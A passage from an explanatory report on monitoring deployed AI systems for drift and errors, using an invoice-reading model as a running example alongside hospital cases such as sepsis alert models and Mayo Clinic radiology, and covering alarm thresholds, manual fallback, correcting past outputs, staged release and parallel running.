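| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Records that the firm has to keep |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Late payments that mostly affect small suppliers |

Unfamiliar inputs fall mainly under functionality. On that topic, participants reported a lack of good ground truth, difficulty detecting drift and declining performance, and the work of following a system over a long period. They also wanted baselines and thresholds that would tell them when to act. As the sampling figures above show, a firm with little ground truth can't measure its baseline precisely, and without a precise baseline it can't set a tight threshold.

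Other barriers affect all six categories, including the cost and privacy concerns mentioned earlier. Human review is hard to expand as fast as the number of users grows. Companies under competitive pressure may neglect monitoring, and a customer often can't see how a vendor's model works or what data it uses. In operational monitoring, records scattered across several systems make faults hard to trace. For example, if the OCR engine, the extraction model and the payment software keep separate logs, the firm may struggle to find where a wrong total came from.

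Participants disagreed or were unsure about who should monitor, how often, and how to combine automatic checks with human ones. In the workshops, they discussed human factors relatively more than the papers did, and security less. Rao and colleagues collected these views but did not test any monitoring method or measure how common each barrier is, so their work is better evidence of what practitioners find difficult than of what works.

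Surveys suggest that many organisations do little monitoring. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment*, a review of AI in hospitals, reports that only 58.1% of a national sample of American hospitals monitored AI after introducing it in 2024, and most of those had no continuous drift detection. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes monitoring in radiology as often manual and reactive, relying on informal feedback, occasional audits and reports of harm.

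### Responding to an alarm

An alarm is useful only if somebody acts on it. One participant in the NIST workshops asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" For the invoice reader, the firm needs to name someone who can act on an alarm, and decide in advance what will trigger a response.

**Setting the threshold.** A threshold that works in one place may fail in another. The new sepsis model caught 60% of cases with a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If the firm tests 100 suppliers each month and accepts a 5% false alarm rate for each, it can expect about five false alarms a month when nothing has changed.

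A simple rule might stop automatic processing for a supplier if clerks find at least two errors in five invoices. With 98% accuracy and independent errors, about one supplier in 260 would trigger the rule by chance. If the reader gets 40% of a supplier's invoices wrong, the rule has a 66% chance of detecting the problem. If the reader gets all of them wrong, the rule always detects the problem.

**Returning to manual processing.** Clerks can enter the affected invoices by hand while the firm looks for the cause. At three minutes each, one supplier's 50 invoices take two and a half hours a month, while all 5,000 would take 250 hours. A firm that has cut its accounts staff may be able to handle the one supplier's invoices but not all 5,000. At the Mayo Clinic, specialists outlined arteries by hand when the algorithm failed. This took a median of 44 minutes per case, compared with 19 when they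 could start from the algorithm's output.

The group then changed its routing rules to stop sending the algorithm images larger than 512 × 512 pixels or with slices thinner than 0.5 mm. This also saved time, because the algorithm had often run for over an hour on such images before failing. In the invoice example, this would mean sending one supplier's documents straight to a clerk while the invoice reader continues with the rest.

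**Correcting past outputs.** The fault began before the alarm, so the firm also has to find the earlier errors. For each value, it needs a record of the original page, the supplier, the date, the software version and any correction. If a supplier changed its layout once and the reader has been wrong ever since, a clerk can find where the errors began without checking every invoice. The clerk checks the middle invoice to see which half contains the change, then repeats this within that half. For 60 invoices, this takes about six checks. The firm can then correct the payments, tax records and supplier comparisons that used the wrong values, and remove those values from its training data.

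Retraining on new examples can teach the reader the layout, but the firm first has to know what kind of shift occurred. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* cites research in which recalibration made calibration worse because a change in the inputs had been mistaken for a change in how common a disease was. In a simulation by Subasri and colleagues, however, updating the model after detecting a shift improved predictions during the pandemic. As with any other change to the reader, the firm should rerun its tests on existing suppliers before using the retrained version.

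Rolling back to the previous software version helps if an update caused the fall in accuracy, but not if a supplier changed its invoices, because the old version wasn't trained on the new layout either. A firm that uses a model over the internet should find out how long the vendor will keep the old version available.

### Whether monitoring comes too late

The objection that monitoring acts after the event is serious if the firm relies on a small random sample. Suppose a new supplier sends 50 invoices a month and the reader understates each by €210. If the firm checks a random 2% of invoices after payment, it will make an average of 49 wrong payments, totalling €10,290, before a clerk checks an invoice from this supplier. If clerks instead check the supplier's first five invoices before payment, they can find the fault before the firm pays any of them. The objection therefore applies more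 to checks made after payment than to monitoring in general.

Staged release also limits the harm. The Mayo Clinic begins with a limited rollout to test the routing rules and computing capacity. Volunteer radiologists then try the algorithm in their normal work, and if it is safe and useful, the clinic usually releases it at one site before adding others. A firm could start its reader on ten suppliers and add more as the results come in. But results from ten suppliers are weak evidence of how the reader will perform on the eleventh, so the firm would need to treat each new supplier as a new stage.

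In parallel running, the new system works alongside the existing process, but nobody acts on its results. If clerks keep entering all 5,000 invoices for a month while the system processes the same pages, its errors cause no wrong payments, and the firm can compare all 5,000 results with the clerks' entries. About 50 of them would come from a format that makes up 1% of the post. However, the firm saves no labour that month.

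Parallel running is not always possible. Wong and colleagues (2026) would have preferred to run both versions of the sepsis model silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. The researchers therefore ran only the old version in the background, while the new one triggered alerts. They used clinicians' orders for antibiotics and tests to identify sepsis. The alerts could have changed when clinicians placed those orders, making the model look more accurate than it was. The number of sepsis cases stayed close to its earlier level, which suggests that the effect was small.

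An existing supplier could still change its layout without notice. With one check per supplier each month, wrong payments could go out for up to a month before a clerk finds the fault. The firm could shorten this delay by comparing each invoice's layout with the supplier's earlier ones and holding payment when the layout changes. That would catch a total that had moved on the page, but not a supplier that began printing the total before tax in the same box.
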